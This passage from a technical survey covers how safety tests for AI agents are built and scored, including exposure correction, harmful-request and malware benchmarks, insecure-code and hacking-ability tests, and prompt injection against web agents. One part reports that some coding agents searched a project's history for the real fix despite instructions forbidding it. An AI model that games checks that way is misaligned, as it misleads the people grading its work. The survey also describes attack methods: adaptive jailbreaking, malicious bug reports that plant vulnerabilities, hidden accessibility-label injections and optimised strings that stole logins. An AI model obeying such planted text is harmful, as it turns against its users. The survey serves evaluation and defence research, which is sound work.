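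Some harm is invisible in the trajectory however good the judge is. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave the same model either the trajectory or read-only tools for inspecting the environment afterwards. Across three environments, there were 127 real harms on which both versions gave a verdict:

| Found by | Harms |
|---|---|
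| Both judges | 66 |
| Only the judge that inspected the environment | 33 |
| Only the judge that read the trajectory | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

In eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge found, the agent went along with a bad instruction but did not change the environment. Most of the 33 harms that the trajectory judge missed involved an action that looked harmless in the record, such as writing a file to an unusual place.

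Combining two separate verdicts worked better than giving one judge both kinds of evidence. On one of the benchmarks, the judge with both made 12.6 tool calls per run, compared to 24.1 for the judge with only the environment, apparently because it relied on the agent's account instead of checking. However, combining separate verdicts raised the number of false alarms on the same benchmark from 6 to 15 out of 86 harmless runs.

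Setia and colleagues used a language model to inspect the environment, so their results don't show that fixed scripts would do as well. When they gave agents open-ended harmful instructions, the benchmark's original scripts caught one of four harms, while the model caught all four. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the problem Vijayvargiya and colleagues had with their own scripts.

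### The results, and where the two methods part

The first version of OpenAgentSafety tested five models, and the conference version added Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the table is more useful for understanding scoring than for judging current agents. "Exposure" is the point in a run when the agent encounters the unsafe content or choice that the test is about.

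| Model | Failed before exposure | Unsafe, all runs (judge) | Unsafe, all runs (rules) | Unsafe by rules but "safe" to the judge, all runs | Unsafe, exposed runs only (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 29.6% | 29.6% | 9.0% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 8.9% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 30.6% | 19.6% | 5.5% | 51.2% |
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 41.3% | 18.3% | 3.7% | 72.7% |
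| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 36.2% | 17.9% | 3.1% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 33.5% | 17.4% | 3.7% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 32.1% | 16.8% | 3.4% | 62.8% |

(GPT-5's figure in the last column is calculated from the others.)

For o3-mini, the judge detected more than twice as much unsafe behaviour as the rules did. The rules barely distinguish the five older models, with figures for exposed runs between 32.3% and 32.9%, while the judge's figures range from 51.2% to 72.7%. Any claim that o3-mini was less safe than Claude Sonnet 3.7 therefore depends on the judge's results.

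The gap disappears for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. One likely reason is that these models are better at completing the actions they attempt, so their unsafe attempts more often leave a trace for the scripts to find. The scripts may also have improved between the two rounds of testing.

The two methods can disagree about individual runs even when their totals match. In 9.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, the rules found harm but the judge had labelled the run safe. Adding these to the 29.6% that the judge flagged gives an unsafe rate of 38.6%, compared with 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore has the lowest unsafe rate according to the judge alone, but not when the rules are included.

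The mix of tasks matters as much as the scoring. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in about 30% of exposed runs when the user was openly malicious, but in 85.7% when nobody had bad intentions. A test with only harmful requests would have made the model look much safer than it was.

### Correcting for runs that fail before exposure

In one OpenAgentSafety task, a customer pushes for a large discount, and the agent has to fetch the price list from OwnCloud before it decides whether to grant it. GPT-4o did not give the unauthorised discount, but only because it could not retrieve the file and so never reached the decision.

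Let *F* be the share of runs that fail before exposure and *C* the share of exposed runs that are unsafe. The share of all runs that are unsafe is then

*U* = (1 − *F*) × *C*.

For Claude Sonnet 4, *U* is (1 − 0.397) × 0.491, or about 30%. For o3-mini, it is (1 − 0.433) × 0.727, or about 41%. The models differ by 24 percentage points on exposed runs but only 12 on all runs.

Suppose a new version of the scaffold handles logins and page redirects better, so that only 10% of runs fail early. The model and its behaviour once exposed stay the same, but Claude Sonnet 4's rate over all runs rises from 30% to 0.90 × 0.491, or 44%, which is higher than o3-mini's 41% in the old scaffold. Someone who compared the two numbers across papers would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 was the less safe model, even though it is much safer in the situations the test is about.

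An experiment on phone agents shows the same effect in the other direction. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, presented models with risky moments from real phone use and recorded whether the next action was safe, unsafe or useless. When they removed the screenshots, the average unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. The unsafe rate fell because the models could no longer see the screen, not because they had become more careful.

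The rate among exposed runs is a better measure of the model's choices, but the runs it leaves out are not a random sample. In OpenAgentSafety, early failures typically came from web navigation, logins and misused tools, and tasks with a browser also had the highest unsafe rates among exposed runs (59% to 75%). A scaffold that navigated better would add more of these risky tasks to the calculation, so *C* would probably rise as well. Each model's rate also covers a different set of tasks, because it includes only those on which that model reached exposure. A fairer comparison would use only tasks on which both models did.

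If every unexposed run had been safe, Claude Sonnet 4's rate with full exposure would be 29.6%, and if every one had been unsafe, it would be 69.3%. For o3-mini, the same limits are 41.3% and 84.6%. These extremes are implausible, but the ranges overlap so much that Claude Sonnet 4 could have done worse than o3-mini if both models had reached the danger every time.

The correction also depends on knowing which runs reached exposure. GPT-4.1, the judge, labeled 42.4% of the GPT-4o sample as early failures, while the human experts labeled 20.7% that way. GPT-4o was unsafe in about 62% of exposed runs by the judge's labels and in 90.4% by the humans' labels. This error is larger than the difference between any two models in the table.

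Searching the transcript for the unsafe content is another, imperfect option. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes such a search over 15,960 attack runs. The search found the injected text in 96.7% of runs where the attack came through a service, but in only 69.3% where it came through a local file. Of the 755 local-file runs where it found nothing, 267 still ended in an unsafe action. Either the search missed the text or the agent did something unsafe for another reason. A more reliable method is to have the environment record when it serves the page, opens the file or delivers the message.

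### Starting the run at the point of exposure

Researchers can also make sure that the agent encounters the threat being tested in every run. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) did this for prompt injection, using websites from WebArena and TheAgentCompany. The researchers ran the same 50 attacks in two ways. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on the page that contained the malicious instructions, all 50 attacks succeeded. When it had to find the page itself, 25 succeeded, and in 15 of the 25 failures it never reached the page. The 100% figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had picked the 50 attacks that worked best when the agent started on the page.

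Newer models rarely fail to navigate. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 had no navigation failures, and 25 of the 50 attacks succeeded. The success rate was also 50% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the remaining attacks failed for a different reason. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the injection and ignored it in the other 25 runs. The exposure problem may therefore shrink as agents improve, but researchers could not tell this from the success rate alone.

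Starting the agent at the dangerous page omits earlier steps that might have made it more or less suspicious. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept those steps in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. They recorded runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, replayed each one exactly up to the step at which the agent first read the injection, and then let the agent continue several times. With reasoning switched on, two runs from the same point agreed in only 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. A single run per task is therefore a poor guide to what a reasoning agent usually does. For Qwen3-8B, identifying the majority outcome with 90% probability took 3 to 11 runs per task on three of the four sets of tasks.

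### Which rate to report

The rate among exposed runs is the right measure for comparing models or checking whether training has made a model more careful. The rate over all runs estimates how often a particular agent would cause harm in use, and it needs to be measured again whenever the scaffold changes. A study of a defence needs both rates, because a defence that makes the agent worse at its tasks will lower the rate over all runs without making the agent more careful.

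Studies should report the counts next to either rate. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), for example, reports an attack success rate of 100% for one agent in one category, but warns that this rate is based on three runs. Studies should also count the runs that reach the step limit, which is 25 turns in *SafePro* (2026), another safety test built on OpenHands.

### Checklist for adding a safety test to a scaffold

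1. Start from an existing benchmark that resembles the planned one, as OpenHands advises in its guide. Check that the two are compatible, since OpenHands' benchmark code does not work with every version of its agent software.
2. For each task, write down the unsafe outcome and the event that counts as exposure before running any model.
3. Have the environment log exposure. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model reached the malicious content in 41 of 43 attacks and followed none of it, so the attack success rate of 0% was not due to attacks that never arrived.
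4. Save a copy of the environment before the run. Setia and colleagues' judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. It also missed a keylogger that had not yet taken effect when it looked.
5. Keep the original check for task success and add the safety checks to it, as in *OSGuard* (2026). Count runs that fail at the task and also do harm, which *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) lists separately.
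6. Decide how to score an agent that stops to ask the user. *BARC-Bench* (2026) treats this as an outcome of its own, provided that the agent has done nothing unsafe first.
7. Test the scoring on simple made-up cases, including an agent that does nothing and a judge that always gives the same answer. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe agent records, answering "unsafe" every time beats five of 21 models on the main metric, according to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026).
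8. Ask at least two people to label a sample of runs from every model, and have them label exposure as well as safety. Judges vary a lot in quality: in *Risky-Bench* (2026), human annotators corrected fewer than 5% of the judge's decisions.
9. Run each task several times, and treat variations on one seed task as related when calculating the margin of error.
10. Publish the number of runs that were unexposed, exposed and safe, and exposed and unsafe, with separate results from the rules and the judge.

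## Studying harmful requests, insecure code and hacking ability with coding scaffolds

An agent that can fix a bug in a repository can also run a destructive script there, add a security hole or exploit an existing one. Coding scaffolds come with a shell and a container and already work on real repositories, so from 2024 on small research groups could study these risks cheaply. Tests of harmful requests cover cases where a user or an outsider wants to do damage. Tests of insecure code look for the mistakes a careless programmer would make, without anyone intending harm. Tests of hacking ability measure what an attacker could achieve with the agent, so a high score means more risk.

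### Harmful requests

In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how agents respond when a user openly asks them to run dangerous code. They defined 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file, visiting a malicious website or running a program with a known weakness, and prepared 30 Python snippets for each. They also translated 20 of the scenarios into Bash. They turned each of the 1,350 snippets into three tests (the code itself, a short English summary and a step-by-step description), for a total of 4,050.

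Every test ran in a container with the files, processes and websites that the code needed. A script then checked the result, such as whether a file was gone, and recorded a refusal, a failed attempt or a successful attack.

The study covered 19 model–scaffold pairs built on ReAct, CodeAct (the design behind OpenHands' default agent) and OpenCodeInterpreter, which gives a code-writing model a Python interpreter. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. Agents refused requests to damage the operating system more often than requests to run code with a subtle weakness, and they complied more often with requests written in English than with requests written as code. Some agents refused more often when an added sentence urged them to run the code.

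OpenCodeInterpreter had a higher refusal rate and a lower attack success rate than ReAct and CodeAct. Guo and colleagues attribute this to restrictions written into OpenCodeInterpreter's code, which would make the difference a property of the scaffold. However, they ran OpenCodeInterpreter with models that its developers had fine-tuned for it, so the models differed too. ReAct and CodeAct can be compared more directly because both ran the ordinary CodeLlama-7B, and the model's refusal and attack success rates still differed between the two scaffolds.

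A second part of RedCode consisted of 160 requests for malware. Each prompt gave the outline of a malicious function, which the model completed either alone or inside a simple agent loop. "Completeness" in the table is GPT-4's score for whether the code included everything the outline described.

| Model | Refused, alone | Refused, as agent | Completeness, alone | Completeness, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
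| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 30.6% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 0.0% | 46.3% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 11.3% | 1.3% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18.1% | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 96.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

GPT-3.5's refusals mostly disappeared in the loop, while those of GPT-4o and Claude Opus hardly changed. A refusal rate measured on a bare model may therefore not predict well how often the same model refuses as an agent. The gains in completeness are less informative, because the agent saw the judge's score and comments and could raise its score by revising its code to do what the judge asked. Antivirus software flagged at most 5.6% of any model's programs.

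RedCode's requests are fixed, but a real attacker who gets a refusal will try again. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) automates these repeated attempts. Its attacking agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, can reword a request, apply published jailbreak methods or ask another model for different code with the same effect. After each attempt, the agent learns from the sandbox whether the damage occurred, and it saves what worked for later tests. The table shows results on 810 RedCode tests.

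| Target | Plain request: succeeded | Plain request: refused | RedCodeAgent: succeeded | RedCodeAgent: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 14.7% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| ReAct | 56.7% | 11.4% | 75.9% | 3.0% |
| MetaGPT | 25.0% | 2.5% | 45.6% | 0.1% |

MetaGPT had the lowest attack success rate of the three scaffolds, but it refused only 2.5% of the plain requests. In more than 70% of cases it tried to comply and failed, so a better model in the same scaffold could make it the most dangerous of the three.

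OpenCodeInterpreter's restrictions gave little protection because they block certain commands by name, and the attacker found other commands that delete the same file. Fixed jailbreak methods did worse than the adaptive attacker, and one of them, AutoDAN, lowered the success rate against OpenCodeInterpreter from 55.5% to 29.3%. An attack on a coding agent must avoid a refusal while keeping the request clear enough for the agent to write working code. The adaptive attacker's figures count a test as a success if any of its tries worked, so they describe the risk from a persistent attacker rather than from a single request.

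Someone other than the user can attack a coding agent, because many projects let anyone file a bug report and a maintainer may hand that report to an agent. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) tested the repair agents SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and ExpeRepair with reports written to produce a patch that fixes the bug but also contains a vulnerability. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) built a larger test set of 750 malicious reports by rewriting each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks in five ways.

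*Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* measures, among other things, the share of correct patches that are also vulnerable. This measure suits a maintainer who merges whatever passes the tests, but it can mislead when used to compare agents. Suppose one agent produces 40 correct patches, 10 of them vulnerable, and a weaker agent produces 20, 6 of them vulnerable. The weaker agent has the worse rate (30% against 25%) even though it adds fewer vulnerable patches to the project.

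### Working code with security holes

SWE-bench's tests check whether a patch works, so they can pass a patch with a security vulnerability. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that separately scores whether code works and whether it is secure. Its 186 tasks come from Python projects in which a programmer wrote an insecure feature that was later fixed. The researchers went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature and asked agents to write it from a description that did not mention the vulnerability.

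SWE-agent did much of the construction, including removing the code, writing the feature request, checking the request against the original fix and setting up the containers. Running the tests on three versions of each project then confirmed that they measured functionality and security correctly. The version without the feature had to fail both sets of tests, the insecure version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both sets.

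In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks a password in the Django web framework. The secure version does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. The function worked, but an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist.

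Zhao and colleagues ran four models in three scaffolds. Each cell below gives the share of all tasks with working code, then the share with code that was both working and secure.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 37.1% / 12.9% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 50.5% / 10.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% |
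| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 34.9% / 6.5% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% |

The scaffold had a large effect on whether the code worked. Kimi K2 completed almost twice as many features in Claude Code as in SWE-agent. It also produced more features that were secure in OpenHands (9.1%) than in SWE-agent (5.4%), because it completed more features in OpenHands. The share of working features that were secure was about a quarter in both.

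To compare security more fairly, the researchers looked only at tasks that every system being compared had solved. The share of secure solutions ranged from 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro among models, and from 17.4% for Claude Code to 23.3% for SWE-agent among scaffolds. The model therefore seems to matter more than the scaffold, but the evidence is thin. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 34 tasks in SWE-agent, so the comparison of models there covers at most 34 tasks, and one task could shift a percentage by three points or more.

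Warnings in the prompt helped only a little. The basic prompt already included a general reminder about security. When SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 was told in addition exactly which type of vulnerability to avoid, the share of secure features rose from 11.8% to 15.1% (from 22 tasks to 28). Asking the agent to work out the likely vulnerabilities itself gave 14.5%, but the share of working features fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

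Newer models have improved much more on function than on security. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in the open scaffold OpenCode wrote working code for 93.01% of the tasks but secure code for 28.49%. It also tests a remedy in the scaffold, which attacks the changed code before accepting a patch and returns any successful attack to the agent for repair, up to five times. This made more patches secure in every reported configuration and largely preserved their function, unlike the warnings in SusVibes.

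Results from commercial tools show the same gap. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard based on an older 200-task version of SusVibes, GPT-5.5 produced working code on 84.9% of tasks and secure code on 24.0% in Cursor, compared with 62.6% and 22.4% in Codex. Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it benefits from low scores. However, its *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports that some agents inflated their scores by searching the project's version history for the real fix, even though their instructions forbade it. Groups building similar tests should delete that history from the container.

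Every SusVibes task is one that a human programmer got wrong, and its security tests look for that particular mistake, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined ordinary bug fixes, using patches that agent developers had already published for the full SWE-bench. They ran three automatic security checkers on the code before and after each patch, kept files in which at least two checkers found a new problem, and reviewed the findings by hand.

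OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, the most of the four scaffolds. But these came from only 11 issues, about 0.5% of the total, and 35 of them came from just three issues. The projects' own developers introduced two vulnerabilities on the same set of issues. The true rates are probably higher, because the checkers miss any flaw they have no rule for. The results don't establish that OpenHands is less secure than SWE-agent, because the published SWE-agent patches came from a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

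An agent may also copy an insecure pattern from the project it is working on. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this with current models in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They took 20 known memory errors in C and C++ projects, removed the code around each one and asked an agent to write it again. Every task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. With five runs per task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% of the time when it was not. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points.

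The effect was smaller when the agent did not need the other code. In 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application alongside unrelated existing ones. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4. Telling agents to be careful with existing code narrowed the gap in the C and C++ tasks but did not close it.

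When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance does not explain these mistakes. Yet the agents rarely warned the user unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A scaffold that adds a review step before the agent finishes might catch many of these errors, though the researchers did not test this.

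The paired design gives good evidence that the surrounding code caused the difference, since the model, scaffold and task stayed the same. It can't be used to rank the models, because each ran in only one scaffold, either Claude Code or Codex. A scaffold that shows the model less of the project might also produce a smaller effect. The researchers chose tasks with similar code nearby and checked only that the C and C++ code compiled, not that it worked, so the 35.4-point figure doesn't estimate the effect in everyday programming.

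### Hacking ability

Studies of hacking ability measure how much an agent could help an attacker. Early ones used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. These contests often call for a debugger or a live connection to a server, and a scaffold that waits for each command to finish handles these poorly. EnIGMA, by Abramovich and colleagues, added interactive tools to SWE-agent for such tasks. A scaffold can limit what a test finds, since a model may look harmless because it has no way to use a debugger.

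Real software is messier than contest puzzles, so *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 real projects. The agent gets the code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The researchers compile the program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop it when a memory error occurs. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, so the agent cannot score by triggering another bug that the repair left in place.

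Of eleven models run in OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 17.9% with extended reasoning switched off. On a 300-task subset, GPT-5 rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning. Three models trained specifically to solve SWE-bench tasks in OpenHands scored 2.0% or less, so their skill at fixing bugs did not carry over. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only about 2.5%, partly because it kept stopping to ask a user for confirmation. Its score is a poor measure of its hacking ability, because an attacker could give that confirmation.

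Wang and colleagues then kept the model fixed at GPT-4.1 and compared four scaffolds: OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex, EnIGMA and an agent from Cybench, another capture-the-flag benchmark. Their overall success rates were similar, but they solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, almost twice as many as the best one alone. OpenHands tended to chain shell commands, while EnIGMA and the Cybench agent relied more on writing scripts.

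Some of this difference could be luck, because the same agent often solves different tasks when researchers rerun it. If four agents each solved a random 9% of the tasks, they would cover about 31% between them, and if they all solved the same tasks, they would cover 9%. The observed 18.4% lies between these values. To measure how much the scaffolds contributed, researchers would have to compare this figure with the combined result of four runs of a single scaffold. For a risk assessment, though, the combined figure is more useful than any of the four scores, because each score is only a lower bound on what the model can do and an attacker can also try several scaffolds.

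A scaffold that does well on one kind of task is also not necessarily the best for another. Yin and colleagues compared seven general-purpose scaffolds and found that GPTswarm was best at detecting vulnerabilities, with 77% accuracy, while OpenHands had the most balanced results in software development.

The CyberGym team also gave OpenHands the latest versions of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw. It found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities with GPT-4.1 and 22 with GPT-5, including 4 that it found with both models. The scaffold was the same, so the difference is good evidence that GPT-5, at the high reasoning setting used, is better at finding vulnerabilities. A test of hacking ability can therefore produce information that is itself dangerous. The researchers reported the flaws to the projects and planned to withhold the inputs that trigger them until a fix was available or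 90 days had passed.

All these scores describe models from 2025, so they do not show current hacking ability. Such scores go out of date quickly, as a related benchmark shows. In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider, an open-source coding assistant, on 200 real vulnerabilities. The best results were 18.0% for triggering a flaw and 34.0% for repairing one. *PatchBench* (September 2026) reported that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's repair tasks, on a budget of at most $5 per task.

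Between these two results, the model and scaffold changed and the benchmark grew to 300 tasks. *PatchBench* also gives reasons to doubt that 97.3% measures repair skill. The vulnerabilities and their fixes are public, so the model may have memorized them. A repair passes if the program compiles and one known attack no longer works, even if the patch broke something else.

*BountyBench* (2025) checks both that a patch stops the attack and that the software still works, and the second check can make a large difference. One agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 34 patches that stopped the attack, but only 24 of them kept the software working. For Codex with o4-mini, 36 of 39 did.

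SEC-bench's tasks may be easier than real vulnerabilities in general, because the benchmark contains only flaws that agents from 2025 could reproduce with the help of a bug report. Lee and colleagues had a team of agents compile each project, reproduce the flaw from its report and prepare a repair. The agents succeeded with 200 of 898 candidates, at a cost of $0.87 per finished task.

Repair tasks also show how much a scaffold can add to a model. *Vul4Py* (2026) checks each patch against an attack and the project's functional tests, followed by manual review. Of 100 vulnerabilities, OpenHands correctly repaired 41, another coding scaffold called Trae Agent repaired 29, and SWE-agent repaired 22. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted directly without a scaffold, repaired 4. All the systems used the same class of model and received the same hints about where to make the change. The scaffolds did better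 mainly because they could run tests and try again. Testing only the bare model would have missed most of this ability, and tests of a model's ability to attack could have the same problem.

Websites are harder to attack in an experiment because the agent first has to get the site running. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) screened 20 agents, including EnIGMA, on three vulnerabilities. They then tested the top three agents on 80 vulnerabilities. These were OpenHands, SWE-agent and the security agent CAI. The screening also considered factors such as the user interface and ease of installation, so the eliminated agents were not necessarily worse at hacking.

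The three agents did reasonably well on flaws in a single code library but consistently failed on those that required several connected services, such as a web server and a database. Agents often ran the right kind of attack but could not trigger the flaw because the site was misconfigured or they could not log in. When the researchers gave the agents incomplete login information, performance fell by more than 33.3%.

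An overall failure in such a test could mean that the model does not understand the vulnerability, or only that it could not start the database. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested setup, locating the flaw and writing the attack as separate tasks, each time supplying the correct results of the earlier stages. The score for writing the attack is the most useful for judging the model, because a human attacker could do the setup. The full run better indicates what the agent could do alone.

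## Testing web agents on open browser scaffolds

A web agent reads pages written by strangers and can post, buy and send messages in the user's name. Its scaffold determines which attacks can reach the model and what a hijacked agent can do.

### What the model sees of a page

A scaffold can give the model a web page's HTML, its accessibility tree (an outline that browsers build for screen readers), a screenshot, or some combination of these. BrowserGym supplies all three and lets the agent's developer choose which to use.

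*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reproduces the accessibility tree of a forum page. Each line gives an element's number, role and label. For example, element 143 is a link labeled "Log in". A prompt injection in a user's post appears in the same list as the site's own links.

| The model receives | Hidden text that can reach it | Attacks it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | Comments, metadata, labels and invisible elements | Text drawn inside an image |
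| Accessibility tree | Image descriptions, labels and some text that the page's styling hides | Text drawn inside an image |
| Screenshot | Very little, though faint or tiny text may get through | Instructions that exist only in the code |

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found injections on live websites in text that was tiny, transparent, low-contrast or outside the visible area. BrowserGym reports how much of each element is visible, so a scaffold could filter out some of these injections. The filter would not catch an instruction in the label of a visible banner.

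*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) tested an attack through the accessibility tree on a BrowserGym agent with Llama-3.1-8B. It used an optimisation algorithm to find text strings that made the model output a chosen action, such as clicking on an advertisement. On each of five real websites, one string worked for at least 83% of 200 different user requests. A string designed to steal login details obtained both the username and password on three of eleven new login pages, and at least one of the two on six.

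The strings did not work on two other models. They might not work in another scaffold either, because Johnson and colleagues optimised them inside BrowserGym's prompt template, and some targeted actions depended on its element numbers. The experiment shows that hidden text can control an agent, but it does not measure how often such attacks succeed against web agents in general.

The actions available to an agent limit the damage a prompt injection can do. By default, BrowserGym offers a model only a set of functions, such as clicking an element or filling in a field. It can also let the model write Python code, which Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn could run untrusted instructions. An injection that succeeds under both settings could do far more harm with Python.

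The scaffold also has to fit the page into the prompt. An accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and raw HTML can exceed a million. One of AgentLab's default methods cuts the page from the bottom, so an injection in the last comment on a long page may never reach the model. Researchers can check whether it did by saving the final prompts.

### WebArena, BrowserGym and AgentLab

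WebArena supplies the websites, BrowserGym connects them to an agent, and AgentLab runs and records the experiments. A researcher adds a task to BrowserGym by writing one function that prepares the page and sets the goal, and another that checks the result after every action.

AgentLab can run only two to four WebArena tasks in parallel, compared with up to 20 tasks on a laptop for other benchmarks. The WebArena sites cause this limit. Agents change them by posting comments or editing profiles, so BrowserGym restores the sites' containers before testing another agent. Some tasks also have to run in a particular order.

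Resetting the browser between runs is not always realistic. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a security study that reuses BrowserGym's observations and actions, keeps saved passwords, cookies and history between runs, as on a normal work computer. The saved data gives an attacker something to steal, but it also means one run can affect the next.

Like SWE-agent, AgentLab's general agent queries the model again when a reply contains no valid action, up to four attempts in total. This matters for safety tests because a refusal in plain prose would normally count as an invalid reply, so the scaffold may prompt the model to reconsider and then record a failure. Researchers need to save the rejected replies to tell refusals from formatting errors.

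### SafeArena: harmful requests with harmless twins

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade et al., 2025) tests whether web agents carry out harmful requests, such as posting misinformation or selling illegal goods. It adds forums and products to four WebArena sites and includes 250 harmful tasks, each paired with a similar harmless one. The agents run through BrowserGym.

In a variation called priming, the agent started on a later page, partway through the task, and the request covered only the remaining steps. The completion rates below combine the published results for hand-written and model-assisted tasks. A language model judged the refusals.

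| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful, started partway | Refused | Refused, started partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.2% | 7.6% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4% | 14.0% | 19.2% | 36.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 8.4% | 11.2% | 22.8% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 24.4% | 26.0% | 33.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

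Llama's results on the harmless tasks show that it completed few harmful requests mainly because it completed few requests of any kind. When it started partway through the tasks, it completed twice as many harmful ones, while its refusal rate barely changed. Most of the increase probably came from having less navigation to do, although Tur and colleagues describe this priming as a jailbreak.

The pairs of harmful and harmless tasks were not perfectly matched. In one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet renamed a product as part of the harmful task but failed the harmless version. The product in the harmful task was near the top of an alphabetical list, while the agent had to scroll to find the one in the harmless task.

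The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4o completed 34.7% of harmful requests. That figure apparently comes from the language-model judge, and the rate under the automatic checks is 22.8%. The 34.7% also cannot be a share of 250 tasks, because that would be 86.75 tasks, but it matches 52 of the 150 hand-written ones.

The "normalized safety score" is the share of completed harmless tasks whose harmful counterpart the agent did not complete. By the automatic checks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 53 harmless tasks and 19 harmful ones, so its score should be at least 64%. The paper reports 55.0%, so the completion and refusal rates are safer to cite.

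### DoomArena: attacks as plug-ins

The attacker in SafeArena is the user, while in *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) the attacker can also control part of the environment. DoomArena wraps an existing environment and inserts malicious content before the agent receives its next observation. The researcher specifies which component the attacker controls, which attack to use and what counts as success. The same attack code can run in BrowserGym or in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

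The researchers added advertising banners to WebArena's forum, with instructions in accessibility labels that users would not see. The agents read only the accessibility tree; an agent that used only screenshots would not have received the labels. The banners hijacked GPT-4o in 80.7% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 60.5%. Pop-ups with hidden instructions hijacked them in 97.4% and 88.5% of tasks, respectively. On the shopping site, banners succeeded in only 25.0% to 40.6% of tasks, depending on the model, so a rate from one website may not apply to another.

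When GPT-4o acted as a judge to detect attacks, both the attack success rate and the agents' task success fell to zero. Task success fell because the agents were designed to abandon a task whenever the judge detected an attack, and every task contained one. Performance on clean pages is a better measure of how much the defence impairs the agents. On those pages, GPT-4o's task success fell from 21.2% to 18.6%, which is within the margin of error.

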